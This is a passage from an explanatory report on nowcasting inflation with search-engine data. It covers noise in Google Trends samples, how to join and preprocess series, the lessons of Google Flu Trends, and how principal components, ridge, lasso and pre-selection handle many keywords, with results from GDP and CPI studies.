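Seventy percent of the t-statistics shrank, compared with the roughly half expected if the published downloads had been typical. Ale and colleagues attribute this to researchers being more likely to report a result if their one download happens to give a strong one, even if they do nothing dishonest. Eleven papers kept every significant result in all 40 repeats, while eight lost a large share of theirs.

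The 31 percent figure doesn't apply directly to inflation models. Most of the 24 papers used searches as the outcome variable, where random noise makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them towards zero. In a nowcast, searches are the predictor, so noise makes the average coefficient too small, while selective reporting favours estimates that are too large.

Noise also affects the choice of keywords. Medeiros and Pires simulated outcomes that depended on 5 of 20 economic search terms, then used lasso, a regression method that drops some predictors, to find the five. With single downloads, 51 to 68 percent of lasso's selections were correct, depending on the country and the simulated coefficients. With averages of seven downloads, the range rose to 65 to 76 percent.

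### Joining two download windows

Google Trends returns daily values only for periods shorter than nine months and weekly values for periods of up to five years, according to *Google Trends*, a chapter of an online guide to marketing research. It returns monthly values for longer periods. A forecaster who wants a long daily or weekly series therefore has to join several windows, each scaled so that its peak is 100.

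The usual method is to let the windows overlap and rescale one to match the other. The table uses invented monthly averages.

| Month | January–June download | May–August download | May–August download, rescaled | Joined series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | – | – | 40 |
| February | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| March | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| April | 70 | – | – | 70 |
| May | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| June | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
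| July | – | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| August | – | 100 | 67 | 67 |

In the two overlapping months, the January–June values add up to 100 and the May–August values to 150. The researcher therefore multiplies every value in the later window by a scaling factor of 100 / 150, or two-thirds. Without rescaling, the joined series would show searches rising from 40 in June to 75 in July, when they rose by only a quarter.

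With real data, the overlapping values won't match exactly. If noise had made June 66 instead of 60 in the later window, the factor would be 100 / 156, and July and August would both be about 4 percent too low. The error would carry over to every later window. Daily data from 2004 to 2026 would need more than thirty windows, and with an independent error of 4 percent at each join, the last could easily be more than 20 percent out of line with the first. Bleher and Dimpfl developed an algorithm for joining many windows, but a forecaster who needs only monthly data can avoid the problem by downloading the whole period at once.

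### Preparing the series

Researchers usually transform the Google Trends index before using it in a regression. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) lists missing values, sampling noise and unexpected long-term trends among the problems they must address. Each transformation removes one problem but can also remove useful information.

Averaging daily or weekly search data by month matches them to the monthly CPI and reduces noise. Ale and colleagues found that results based on daily data held up much worse than those based on weekly or monthly data, although only two of the 24 papers used daily data. But averaging hides when in the month searches rose. If petrol prices jump on the 25th and searches surge, the forecaster can't tell from the monthly average that most of the effect will show up in next month's inflation.

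Taking logarithms of the search index turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, so a rise from 20 to 40 counts as much as one from 40 to 80. It also keeps Google's arbitrary scale from affecting these steps, because multiplying the index by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm. But zero has no logarithm, so some researchers drop the zeros, which removes the months when people searched least. Google also rounds the index to whole numbers, and at the low end a change from 1 to 2 counts as a doubling even if it is mostly noise.

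Differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the month before, removes slow drift but is the riskiest step for a noisy index. Suppose the true index has a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive months, and the noise has a variance of 25. In the original series, true movements make up 100 / 125, or 80 percent, of the variance. After differencing, the variance of the true movements falls to 2 × 100 × (1 − 0.9) = 20, while the noise variance doubles to 50, so true movements make up only 20 / 70, or 29 percent, of the variance. Differencing also removes the level of searches, which shows whether people are paying unusual attention to inflation.

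Seasonal adjustment removes recurring patterns from search data, such as the searches for "inflation" that Ukrainian students probably make when term papers are due. A search index should be adjusted if the target CPI series is adjusted and left unadjusted otherwise, because an unadjusted index may help predict the seasonal movements in the unadjusted CPI.

Removing a long-term trend from a search index corrects the slow downward drift in old search terms, but it can also remove changes that reflect long swings in inflation. For example, subtracting a flexible curve fitted to the index from 2015 to 2025 may remove part of the 2021–22 surge. The curve's value for 2020 would also depend on searches made in 2022, which nobody had in 2020. In an out-of-sample test, researchers should therefore re-estimate trends and seasonal patterns at each step, using only earlier data.

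### Histories downloaded after the event

A researcher who tests nowcasts for 2015 usually downloads the historical search data years later, and these differ from the data a forecaster would have seen in 2015. In *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, Varian responds to the economist Simon van Norden, who had complained that the historical values now available are "not the same as those that were available in the past". Van Norden's example was the data from Choi and Varian's 2012 paper.

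The difference comes from later peaks as well as new samples, because a higher peak changes how earlier values are rounded. Suppose a term had values of 40 and 44 in two months of 2015, and searches in 2022 were ten times as high as the old peak. A download from 2026 would show both months as 4, so the test would make searches look less useful than they were. Averaging 20 recent downloads makes searches look more useful, because it gives the model cleaner data than a forecaster with one download would have had.

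Forecasters can avoid both problems by saving a dated copy of every download. Some institutions have also had access to fixed data. *Google data in bridge equation models for German GDP* uses a set of search series that Google supplied to the European Central Bank. These series also come from random samples, but Google doesn't revise them, so a test based on them is closer to real-time use.

### Google Flu Trends

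Saving old downloads doesn't help if people start searching differently or Google changes its search engine. The best-documented example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically published the official figures about two weeks late.

Google's engineers built Google Flu Trends by comparing 50 million search terms with 1,152 observations of flu activity and keeping the best matches. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, point out that some terms were bound to match by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The model was partly detecting winter, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the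 usual flu season.

Google updated its Flu Trends model in 2009, but the model then began to overestimate doctor visits for flu-like illness. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the model was predicting more than twice the proportion of such visits that the CDC did. Lazer and colleagues compared it with a simple model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year.

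| Model of US doctor visits for flu-like illness | Mean absolute error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

The searches still contained useful information. Adding them to the CDC model cut its error by a quarter, partly because the combined model could correct for Google's recent errors. Google's mistake was to use searches without the official data already available. Choi and Varian recommended a procedure for economic statistics that guards against this by starting from the best model without searches.

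Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine had caused the overestimates. Many people blamed alarming news coverage, which can make healthy people search for flu, but Lazer and colleagues thought this couldn't explain two years of errors, since earlier flu scares hadn't caused similar ones. As for the search changes, Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Either change could have produced more flu searches without any more flu. The evidence is circumstantial, but searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold followed the model's errors closely.

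Google closed Flu Trends in 2015. An inflation model faces the same risks, with far less data to detect them. Monthly records from 2004 to 2026 contain 276 observations, compared with the flu model's 1,152. If Google starts suggesting "inflation forecast" to everyone who types "inflation", the index for the longer phrase will rise whatever happens to prices. Searches can also move away from Google. Cebrián and Domenech note that travellers increasingly go straight to apps such as Skyscanner and Booking. Shoppers who use a price-comparison app would likewise disappear from Google's data.

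### Changes to Google Trends since 2025

Google (2025) announced a programming interface (API) for Google Trends on 24 July 2025. It lets software request data directly, on a scale that stays the same across requests. A forecaster can therefore download only the newest month and add it to a saved series, without the rescaling in the table above. The values still measure relative interest, not the number of searches, and Google didn't mention any change to the sampling in the announcement.

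The API's main limitation is that it covers only the last 1,800 days, or about 59 months. In December 2026 this reached back to about January 2022, so it left out all the years of low inflation before the surge. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google Trends*, reports that the API was still a test version in August 2026 and that researchers had to apply to use it. The developers of Pytrends, an unofficial program that many people used for automatic downloads, archived it in April 2025 and have not maintained it since.

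Google also redesigned the website's main research page in January 2026. In September it added a filter to that page that limits results to one category of searches (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Trends Explore Page Adds Filter By Category*). This could help with ambiguous keywords. An English-language index for "inflation", for example, may include searches about tyre pressure.

### Searches that move to AI assistants

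People can now ask an AI assistant about prices instead of using a search engine. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, by Padilla, Lam and colleagues, measured how adopting an assistant affected US desktop users' searches in 2022 and 2023. Adopters' total searches and Google searches changed little at first but fell substantially from about 20 weeks after they started using an assistant. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, 2,041 of the panel's more than one million users adopted ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard. That is about 0.2 percent, too few to have had much effect on a national search index at the time.

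*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a newer study of US desktop users, found that conventional searches again declined after households adopted ChatGPT. The decline came sooner in households that adopted it on or after 5 February 2025, when anyone could use its web search without an account. But existing users' searches did not change detectably when OpenAI widened access to that feature.

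A Google Trends index measures a term's share of all searches, so a fall in total searches doesn't necessarily change it. If assistants replace 10 percent of all searches and 10 percent of those for "inflation", the share stays the same. If they replace 10 percent of all searches but 30 percent of those for "inflation", the share falls by 22 percent, and a model estimated on older data would estimate lower inflation as a result. The Baidu Index, which measures search volume, would fall in both cases. The American estimates cover searches on all subjects, so they don't show whether questions about prices are moving to assistants faster than other questions.

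## How principal components and shrinkage handle many keywords

Even with clean search data, a forecaster may have too many keywords. Someone with 150 months of inflation figures can easily collect several hundred search series, many of which rise and fall together. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the usual way to estimate a regression, then gives unreliable coefficients. Principal components regression, ridge regression and lasso fit past inflation slightly less well but produce steadier nowcasts.

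### Why ordinary least squares fails

With n keywords and T months of data, the regression is

yₜ = β₁x₁ₜ + β₂x₂ₜ + … + βₙxₙₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is inflation in month t minus its average, xᵢₜ is the search index for keyword i, βᵢ is that keyword's coefficient and εₜ is the error. The researcher first standardises each index by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so Google's arbitrary scales don't matter. The equation leaves out past inflation for simplicity, but a forecaster can add it and exempt its coefficients from shrinkage.

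OLS chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. With 200 keywords and 150 months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit past inflation perfectly, and OLS can't choose between them. With fewer keywords than months there is a single answer, but it may still be poor. If the keywords are normally distributed and the error has variance σ², the expected squared error in a new month is roughly

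σ² × (1 + n / (T − n − 1))

The forecaster can't avoid the σ² in the mean squared error, but the rest comes from errors in the estimated coefficients. Even if the equation is correct, with 150 months of data, 10 keywords make the RMSE about 4 percent larger than σ, and 100 keywords make it 74 percent larger.

Correlated keywords also make the individual coefficients hard to interpret. If two keywords have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. OLS might give "petrol price" a coefficient of 0.9 and "fuel price" one of −0.8 when both should be 0.05. These errors cancel out while the two searches move together, but they make the nowcast very inaccurate in a month when the searches diverge.

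### Principal components regression

A principal component is a weighted sum of all the keywords:

fⱼₜ = v₁ⱼx₁ₜ + v₂ⱼx₂ₜ + … + vₙⱼxₙₜ

where fⱼₜ is the value of component j in month t and vᵢⱼ is the weight of keyword i. The squared weights add up to 1. The first component uses the weights that make its variance as large as possible. Each later component does the same, but must be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The size of component j is dⱼ², the sum of its squared values over the T months.

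For two keywords with a correlation of 0.9, the components are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The sum accounts for 95 percent of the total variance, so a researcher who keeps only the sum loses 5 percent of the variation in searches.

Because the components are uncorrelated, OLS can estimate the coefficient of each one separately:

aⱼ = (fⱼ₁y₁ + … + fⱼTyT) / dⱼ²

The variance of this estimate is σ²/dⱼ², so the coefficients of small components are the least precise. Principal components regression keeps the k largest components and drops the others, which gives the nowcast a₁f₁ₜ + … + aₖfₖₜ. Every keyword still affects the nowcast through its weights, but the researcher estimates only k coefficients from the inflation data instead of n.

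### Ridge regression

Ridge regression keeps every component but reduces the influence of the small ones. It minimises

Σₜ(yₜ − β₁x₁ₜ − … − βₙxₙₜ)² + λ(β₁² + … + βₙ²)

The researcher chooses the number λ, which sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. With λ = 0 the result is OLS, and as λ increases all the coefficients move towards zero.

The effect is easiest to see on the components. Replacing the keywords with their components leaves the sum of squared coefficients unchanged, so ridge can treat each component on its own. For component j, it chooses the coefficient bⱼ that minimises

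Σₜ(yₜ − bⱼfⱼₜ)² + λbⱼ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

−2Σₜfⱼₜ(yₜ − bⱼfⱼₜ) + 2λbⱼ = 0

and therefore

bⱼ = Σₜfⱼₜyₜ / (dⱼ² + λ) = aⱼ × dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + λ)

Ridge regression multiplies each component's OLS contribution by dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ). Principal components regression multiplies the first k contributions by 1 and the rest by 0. The table compares the two methods for four keywords over 25 months.

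| Size of component, d² | OLS | Principal components regression, k = 2 | Ridge, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The two methods often give similar nowcasts because their multipliers make both rely mainly on the large components. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008) make this point with the same comparison in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*. Stock and Watson show in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* that several other forecasting methods also amount to multiplying the contributions of uncorrelated predictors in this way.

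De Mol and colleagues also interpret λ as reflecting what the researcher expects before seeing the data. If the true coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the appropriate λ is σ²/τ². Shrinkage should therefore be stronger when inflation data are noisier or the expected effects are smaller.

### Lasso

Lasso replaces the squared coefficients in the penalty with their absolute values:

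Σₜ(yₜ − β₁x₁ₜ − … − βₙxₙₜ)² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₙ|)

Lasso's absolute-value penalty allows coefficients to be exactly zero. For a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others and scaled so that its squared values add up to 1, lasso chooses the coefficient b that minimises (b − a)² + λ|b|, where a is the OLS coefficient. For positive b, setting the derivative to zero gives b = a − λ/2. If a is between −λ/2 and λ/2, the best choice is b = 0. Lasso therefore moves each coefficient towards zero by the same amount and drops predictors whose coefficients are too small, while ridge reduces each coefficient by the same percentage.

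| OLS coefficient | Ridge, λ = 0.25 | Lasso, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.06 | −0.05 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.20 |

The methods differ most when keywords are near-duplicates. Suppose "petrol price" and "fuel price" have identical indices and a combined coefficient of 0.4. The ridge penalty is proportional to 0.4² = 0.16 if one keyword gets the whole coefficient, but only to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if they share it equally, so ridge splits it. The lasso penalty is the same either way. With real data, small amounts of noise determine which keyword lasso keeps, and a few more months of data can reverse the choice. Searches for "fuel price" may therefore still be related to inflation even if lasso drops them. The elastic net, which adds the two penalties, tends to keep similar keywords as a group.

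### When the largest components are unrelated to inflation

Principal components summarise the variation in searches without using any information about inflation. With 300 shopping keywords, the largest component may follow the Christmas season or the growth of online shopping. Such a component could account for half the variation in searches without helping to nowcast inflation.

A small component can also contain information about inflation. Suppose "petrol price" and "car insurance" have a correlation of 0.9 because both rise when people think about their cars. Their sum measures interest in motoring, while their difference measures interest in petrol prices in particular. Over 100 months, the two components have d² values of 190 and 10. If inflation depends on the difference, principal components regression with k = 1 omits it, and ridge with λ = 10 halves its contribution.

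De Mol and colleagues warn that principal components and ridge do badly when the target is closely related to a small component. Lasso can avoid this because it uses the target to select predictors.

However, keeping small components brings in more of the sampling noise in Google Trends. If noise makes up 5 percent of each keyword's variance and is independent between keywords, it adds about 5 to the d² of every component over 100 months. Noise would then make up less than 3 percent of the motoring component but half of the difference component. Averaging several downloads is therefore especially useful when the forecaster keeps small components.

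Like principal components, partial least squares builds a few weighted sums of the keywords, but it chooses the weights so that the sums move closely with the target. This makes it less likely to miss a relevant component but more likely to overfit.

### Choosing keywords by their link to inflation

Another remedy is to remove irrelevant keywords before using principal components or ridge. In *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, Ferrara and Simoni (2020) do this by following Jushan Bai and Serena Ng's earlier work on "targeted predictors". They run a separate regression for each search series, with the official indicators included, and keep the series if its t-statistic is far enough from zero. An inflation forecaster could do the same, with past inflation among the official indicators, so that a keyword must add to what past inflation already explains.

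Ferrara and Simoni prove that, as the number of observations grows, this procedure keeps every relevant series with a probability approaching one. The proof assumes that the observations are independent, which isn't true of most economic data. The procedure can also keep irrelevant series, and at the 5 percent level, about 89 of 1,776 unrelated series would pass. Ridge is useful here because it limits how much these series distort the nowcast.

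Spike-and-slab selection chooses keywords and estimates their coefficients together. In the version that *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) describes, each keyword has a probability q of being in the model. If it is included, its coefficient comes from a normal distribution (the "slab"); otherwise, its coefficient is zero (the "spike"). *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) instead uses a narrow distribution around zero for the spike, which has almost the same effect.

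The computer then compares many combinations of keywords and averages their nowcasts, giving more weight to combinations that explain past inflation well. It also calculates an inclusion probability for each keyword. Two near-duplicates might each get about 50 percent, which is more accurate than choosing only one, as lasso does.

A keyword's posterior inclusion probability depends partly on q, its prior inclusion probability. Suppose the inflation data are 20 times as probable if a keyword belongs in the model as if it doesn't. The keyword's posterior inclusion probability is then 95 percent with q = 0.5 but only 17 percent with q = 0.01. A researcher can estimate q from the data, but a short monthly series may not contain enough information to do so precisely.

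### Setting λ and k without using future data

The most direct way to choose λ is to imitate real forecasting. Choosing the best in-sample fit would always give λ = 0. With 150 months of data, a researcher might try 20 values of λ, use each one to nowcast months 91 to 120 from earlier data only, and choose the value with the smallest errors. Months 121 to 150 then provide the out-of-sample test. The researcher can choose the number of components k in the same way. Standardising the keywords, calculating the component weights and pre-selecting series must also use only earlier months.

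Ordinary cross-validation leaves out random groups of months and predicts them from all the others, including later ones. This is risky for annual inflation because the annual rates for neighbouring months cover overlapping periods, so the model would look accurate just because it was fitted to the months on either side.

Other methods use all the past data but penalise complexity. Ferrara and Simoni use generalised cross-validation (GCV), which chooses the λ that minimises

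GCV(λ) = (mean squared in-sample error) / (1 − m/T)²

where m is the sum of the ridge multipliers dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ) and measures the effective number of coefficients. In the table with four components, OLS has m = 4 and ridge has m = 2.4. With 25 months, GCV would prefer OLS only if its mean squared in-sample error were at least 14 percent lower. Ferrara and Simoni prove that in large samples this choice is about as good for new data as the best possible λ.

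The Schwarz information criterion (BIC) adds a fixed penalty for each coefficient. With 150 months of data, an extra keyword has to reduce the in-sample mean squared error by about 3.3 percent to be worth including. *Google data in bridge equation models for German GDP* uses this criterion for lasso and limits the model to six non-zero coefficients. It chooses the number of principal components with a scree test, which drops the components after the point where their variances level off.

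Some studies report results for many values of λ or k, which shows how sensitive a method is to that choice. But the best of these results overstates what a forecaster could have achieved, because nobody knew in advance which value would work best.

### Many small effects or a few large ones

Whether ridge or lasso should do better depends on how information about inflation is spread across the keywords. Economists describe a model as "dense" if many predictors have small effects and "sparse" if only a few have any effect. Principal components and ridge suit dense models, while lasso suits sparse ones.

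Searches could be dense if they all reflect the same underlying worry about prices. If each keyword's index equals this worry plus independent noise with the same variance as the worry, the best estimate of the worry gives each of n keywords a weight of 1/(n + 1) and recovers n/(n + 1) of its variance. A single keyword recovers 50 percent, five recover 83 percent and 100 recover 99 percent. Each keyword's weight gets smaller as the list grows, so λ should increase with the number of keywords. De Mol and colleagues prove more generally that ridge forecasts approach the best possible ones as data accumulate, provided that most predictors are informative and shrinkage increases with the number of predictors.

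The example also shows why lasso can do well in a dense model. Almost any five keywords recover most of the information, so lasso may choose different keywords every year without becoming much less accurate.

In a sparse model, by contrast, averaging is harmful. If only one of 100 uncorrelated keywords is related to inflation, the average of all 100 has a correlation of 0.1 with it.

De Mol and colleagues tested the methods on 131 monthly American series, which included prices, wages and industrial production but no search data. They forecast CPI inflation and industrial production a year ahead for 1970 to 2002, using the previous ten years of data each time. This resembles the keyword problem because there were more predictors (131) than months of data (at most 120). Over the whole period, principal components, ridge and lasso all had much smaller errors than the random-walk benchmark, and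 their forecasts were highly correlated with one another. Ridge worked well with λ between half and ten times the number of predictors, and lasso did when it kept 5 to 25 predictors.

Most of the advantage disappeared after 1985, when American inflation became harder to predict. Principal components did worse than the random walk then, while some versions of ridge did slightly better for inflation. Lasso selected different variables at the start and end of the test, usually from the same economic category. De Mol and colleagues suggest that using all the variables gives some protection when individual relationships change. The same reasoning applies to keywords, which can stop helping to predict inflation when people change the words they use.

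Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, used a spike-and-slab model to compare dense and sparse models on data from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance. The results gave weight to many different models, often with many predictors each, rather than to a single small set of predictors. In an earlier draft, they reported that a clear sparse pattern appeared only when their prior strongly favoured very small models. According to *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, in five of the six applications the data favoured a model that wasn't sparse.

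Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, which nowcasts Australian wage growth using the text of about 22,000 interviews that Reserve Bank of Australia staff held with firms and other organisations. Adding measures from this text made the nowcasts around 20 percent more accurate than those from the Bank's existing model, and most of the gain came from a small number of measures. This may be because some of the measures were direct statements about wages, such as the pay growth firms reported. Search data may contain a few equally direct keywords, so the forecaster has no reason to assume a dense model without testing it.

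### Pre-selection in GDP nowcasts

Several researchers have tried these methods on search data to nowcast gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Their results show how the methods perform with hundreds of search series, but not whether searches predict inflation. GDP is harder to nowcast than inflation in one respect, because quarterly data give only four observations a year.

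Ferrara and Simoni nowcast GDP growth in the euro area, the United States and Germany. They had 296 weekly Google series for each country and 1,776 for the euro area, where they combined the series for six countries. Their official data were industrial production and a survey of business or economic sentiment. They used a separate model for each of the 13 weeks of the quarter, so each nowcast used only the data available by then. The table shows relative RMSEs for week 13, calculated from their results. The pre-selected model uses both official data and Google data.

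| Area and test period | Pre-selected ridge, relative to ridge with all Google series | Pre-selected ridge, relative to official data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2008–09 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Euro area, 2014–16 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Euro area, 2017–18 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| United States, 2008–09 | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| United States, 2014–16 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| United States, 2017–18 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Germany, 2008–09 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
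| Germany, 2014–16 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| Germany, 2017–18 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Pre-selection reduced errors in seven of the nine comparisons, sometimes by a large amount. Ridge can shrink the contributions of irrelevant series but can't remove them, and hundreds of small contributions still add noise. Pre-selection did worst in the euro area during the 2008–09 recession. For the early 2008 model, the selection from 1,776 series relied on at most about eleven quarters of data, all from before the recession.

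The gains over official data are less reliable. Each test period has only six to nine quarters, and the benchmark was sometimes weak. In Germany in 2017–18, the RMSE of the model with official data alone rose from 0.36 in week 11 to 0.64 in week 13, although it had more data by then. The relative RMSE was 0.86 in week 11 and 0.45 in week 13. The models in the table also leave out past GDP growth, so they don't show whether searches improve on an autoregression.

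Ferrara and Simoni conclude that using Google data alone, without pre-selection, is best in recessions. That worked well in the euro area for most of the quarter. In the United States, however, official data alone gave smaller errors in weeks 5 and 13.

### Broad categories and detailed ones

Pre-selection matters more when the search data are very detailed. Bantis, Clements and Urquhart (2023), in *Forecasting GDP growth rates in the United States and Brazil*, started with 115 American and 96 Brazilian economic indicators. They then added Google's 25 broad search categories, such as "Finance" and "Travel", and finally 272 subcategories. Their dynamic factor model extracts principal components and estimates how these change from month to month, so it can handle series with different publication dates. They tested it on the 21 quarters from mid-2014 to mid-2019.

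The table shows relative RMSEs for nowcasts at the end of each quarter. The benchmark is an autoregression that uses only the previous quarter's GDP growth.

| Country and method | Economic indicators | With broad categories | With subcategories too |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no pre-selection | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| United States, lasso pre-selection | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| United States, elastic net pre-selection | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
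| Brazil, no pre-selection | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Brazil, lasso pre-selection | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Brazil, elastic net pre-selection | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Most of the gain over the autoregression came from the economic indicators. In the United States, adding broad search categories without pre-selection reduced the relative RMSE by about a tenth, from 0.76 to 0.68.

Without pre-selection, adding the subcategories nearly doubled the error for Brazil. They made up 272 of the 393 series, so the largest components probably followed variation in searches that had little to do with GDP. Elastic net pre-selection avoided this problem, but it raised the error by about 50 percent when the model included only the indicators and broad categories.

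Pre-selection was also more useful for predicting the next quarter than the current one. With economic indicators and broad categories, it reduced errors one quarter ahead by an average of 25 percent in Brazil and 8 percent in the United States. For nowcasts, it made almost no difference in Brazil and increased errors by 2 percent in the United States. For estimates made after the quarter ended but before the official GDP figure came out, it increased errors by 24 percent in Brazil and 9 percent in the United States. By then the official indicators covered most of the quarter, and dropping some of them removed useful information.

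No method was consistently best. Lasso had the smallest error in 16 of the 45 combinations of country, dataset and forecast date, more than any other method. Bantis and colleagues also tried switching to whichever method had been most accurate over the previous four quarters, which a real forecaster could do. This approach was best in 10 cases. The comparison covered only 21 quarters, so much of the difference between the methods could be luck.

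### Components, lasso and judgement in Germany

*Google data in bridge equation models for German GDP* compares more ways of choosing search data. The benchmark is a version of the Bundesbank's forecasting model, which predicts monthly indicators such as industrial production and uses them to estimate the parts of GDP. The test replaces the business surveys in some of these equations with Google data, so it measures whether searches work better than surveys, not whether using both would improve the forecasts. For the hand-picked version, the researchers chose broad search categories they considered relevant. The forecasts were made from mid-2013 to the end of 2016.

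| Time of forecast | Principal components | Partial least squares | Lasso | Hand-picked categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks before the quarter ended | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 7 weeks before | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 1 week before | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 3 weeks after | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Partial least squares had the largest gain and the largest loss in the table, as one might expect from a method that follows the target closely. Hand-picked categories did about as well as principal components at all four dates. Hand-picked subcategories did worse than hand-picked broad categories at most dates, which fits the finding of Bantis and colleagues that more detailed search data didn't help. Adding Google data to the surveys, instead of replacing them, didn't significantly improve accuracy.

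### Romania and the effect of one extreme quarter

In the National Bank of Romania study *De la căutările online la prognoze macroeconomice*, Gălățescu (2025) nowcast Romanian GDP with 99 standard indicators and 293 Google series. The test covered the nine quarters from late 2020 to the end of 2022 and used the data available at the time of each forecast. Because each model had only 20 quarters of data, Gălățescu kept only series with a correlation of at least 0.8 with GDP before applying ridge, lasso or the elastic net.

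Gălățescu concludes that combining Google data with standard indicators tends to improve forecasts, but the gains over standard indicators alone are small. For the six nowcasts in each quarter, measured against provisional GDP figures, the RMSE relative to standard indicators alone ranged from 0.76 to 1.14 for ridge and from 0.99 to 1.09 for lasso. For the average of the three methods it ranged from 0.97 to 1.11, so on the whole the searches added nothing. The combined data did much better than Google data alone, with a relative RMSE as low as 0.42, but that improvement comes from the standard indicators.

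With the combined data, lasso's errors were 10 percent larger than ridge's in the first month of the quarter and 11 to 20 percent smaller in the second and third. Gălățescu used lasso only to choose the variables and then estimated their coefficients by OLS, so the comparison also reflects the removal of shrinkage and doesn't settle whether Romanian data are sparse.

Otherwise unrelated series could pass even a correlation threshold of 0.8, because every five-year window except the first included the spring of 2020, when lockdowns suddenly changed both searches and output. If two series are unrelated for 19 quarters and then both fall by ten times their usual standard deviation in the same quarter, their correlation over the 20 quarters would be about 0.83.

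Inflation forecasters face the same risk with the 2021–22 surge, because many searches that rose then could pass a correlation test without being useful in normal months. A simple check is to repeat the pre-selection without the surge and see which keywords still pass.

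## What in-sample regressions show about keyword lists

Tang and Lei (2023), in *Research on CPI Prediction Based on Natural Language Processing*, applied the same mixture of correlation screening and principal components to inflation itself. They started with 41 seed keywords, used language models to add 103 more, and compared how well the two lists explain monthly inflation in China. R², the share of variation explained, was 0.481 for the seed list and 0.528 for the expanded list. Both figures measure in-sample fit, and much of that fit could come from how they chose the predictors.

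### From 41 keywords to 144

The seeds are 18 macroeconomic terms, such as "inflation", "deposit rate" and "tax", and 23 items from the consumer basket, such as "pork", "rent" and "gasoline". Tang and Lei collected passages of about 300 to 500 words on these subjects from Baidu Baike, Baidu's online encyclopedia, and used two language models to pick more terms from these passages.

BERT, a Google model from 2018, turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

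cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| and |b| are their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Tang and Lei kept words whose similarity to a seed was above 0.9.

Tang and Lei gave each passage to PanGu, a 200-billion-parameter Chinese language model from 2021 that writes text one word at a time, and had it list the keywords. Ten runs produced the same keywords, so the extraction is stable, but that doesn't make the keywords useful. They then kept the terms that appeared on both models' lists and had Baidu Index data.

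| Step | Macroeconomic terms | Basket items |
|---|---|---|
| Seed keywords | 18 | 23 |
| Similar to a seed, according to BERT | 166 | 400 |
| Important in the passage, according to PanGu | 782 | 1,138 |
| Added to the seeds | 27 | 76 |

The additions include "swine fever" and "pig prices", which an economist working from the basket's categories could easily miss. African swine fever reached China in 2018 and later drove up the price of pork. But the additions also include "fish gallbladder", "tobacco seedlings" and "learning". Encyclopedias, like central bank press releases, have their own vocabulary, and few shoppers worried about prices would type these terms.

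Almost all the new basket terms are bare product names, so their expected sign is unclear. The list also covers some subjects more heavily than others. At least five additions concern tobacco, and principal components tend to give more weight to a subject with many similar keywords. Tobacco's influence on the model therefore depends partly on how many tobacco words the encyclopedia uses, rather than on how much households spend on tobacco.

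### The regression on 120 months

Tang and Lei used data from January 2011 to January 2022. They averaged the daily Baidu Index by month, then calculated the month-to-month percentage changes in that average and in the CPI. They then lagged both series by 1 to 12 months. Calculating the changes and lags uses up the first 13 months of data and leaves 120 months.

With 12 lags each, 144 keywords give 1,728 possible predictors, and the lags of inflation add another 12. Tang and Lei removed every series whose correlation with inflation was below 0.3 in absolute value, which left 71. They reduced these to six principal components for each list and regressed inflation on the components.

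| | Seed keywords | Expanded list |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the predictors that the six components cover | 81% | 73% |
| R² | 0.481 | 0.528 |
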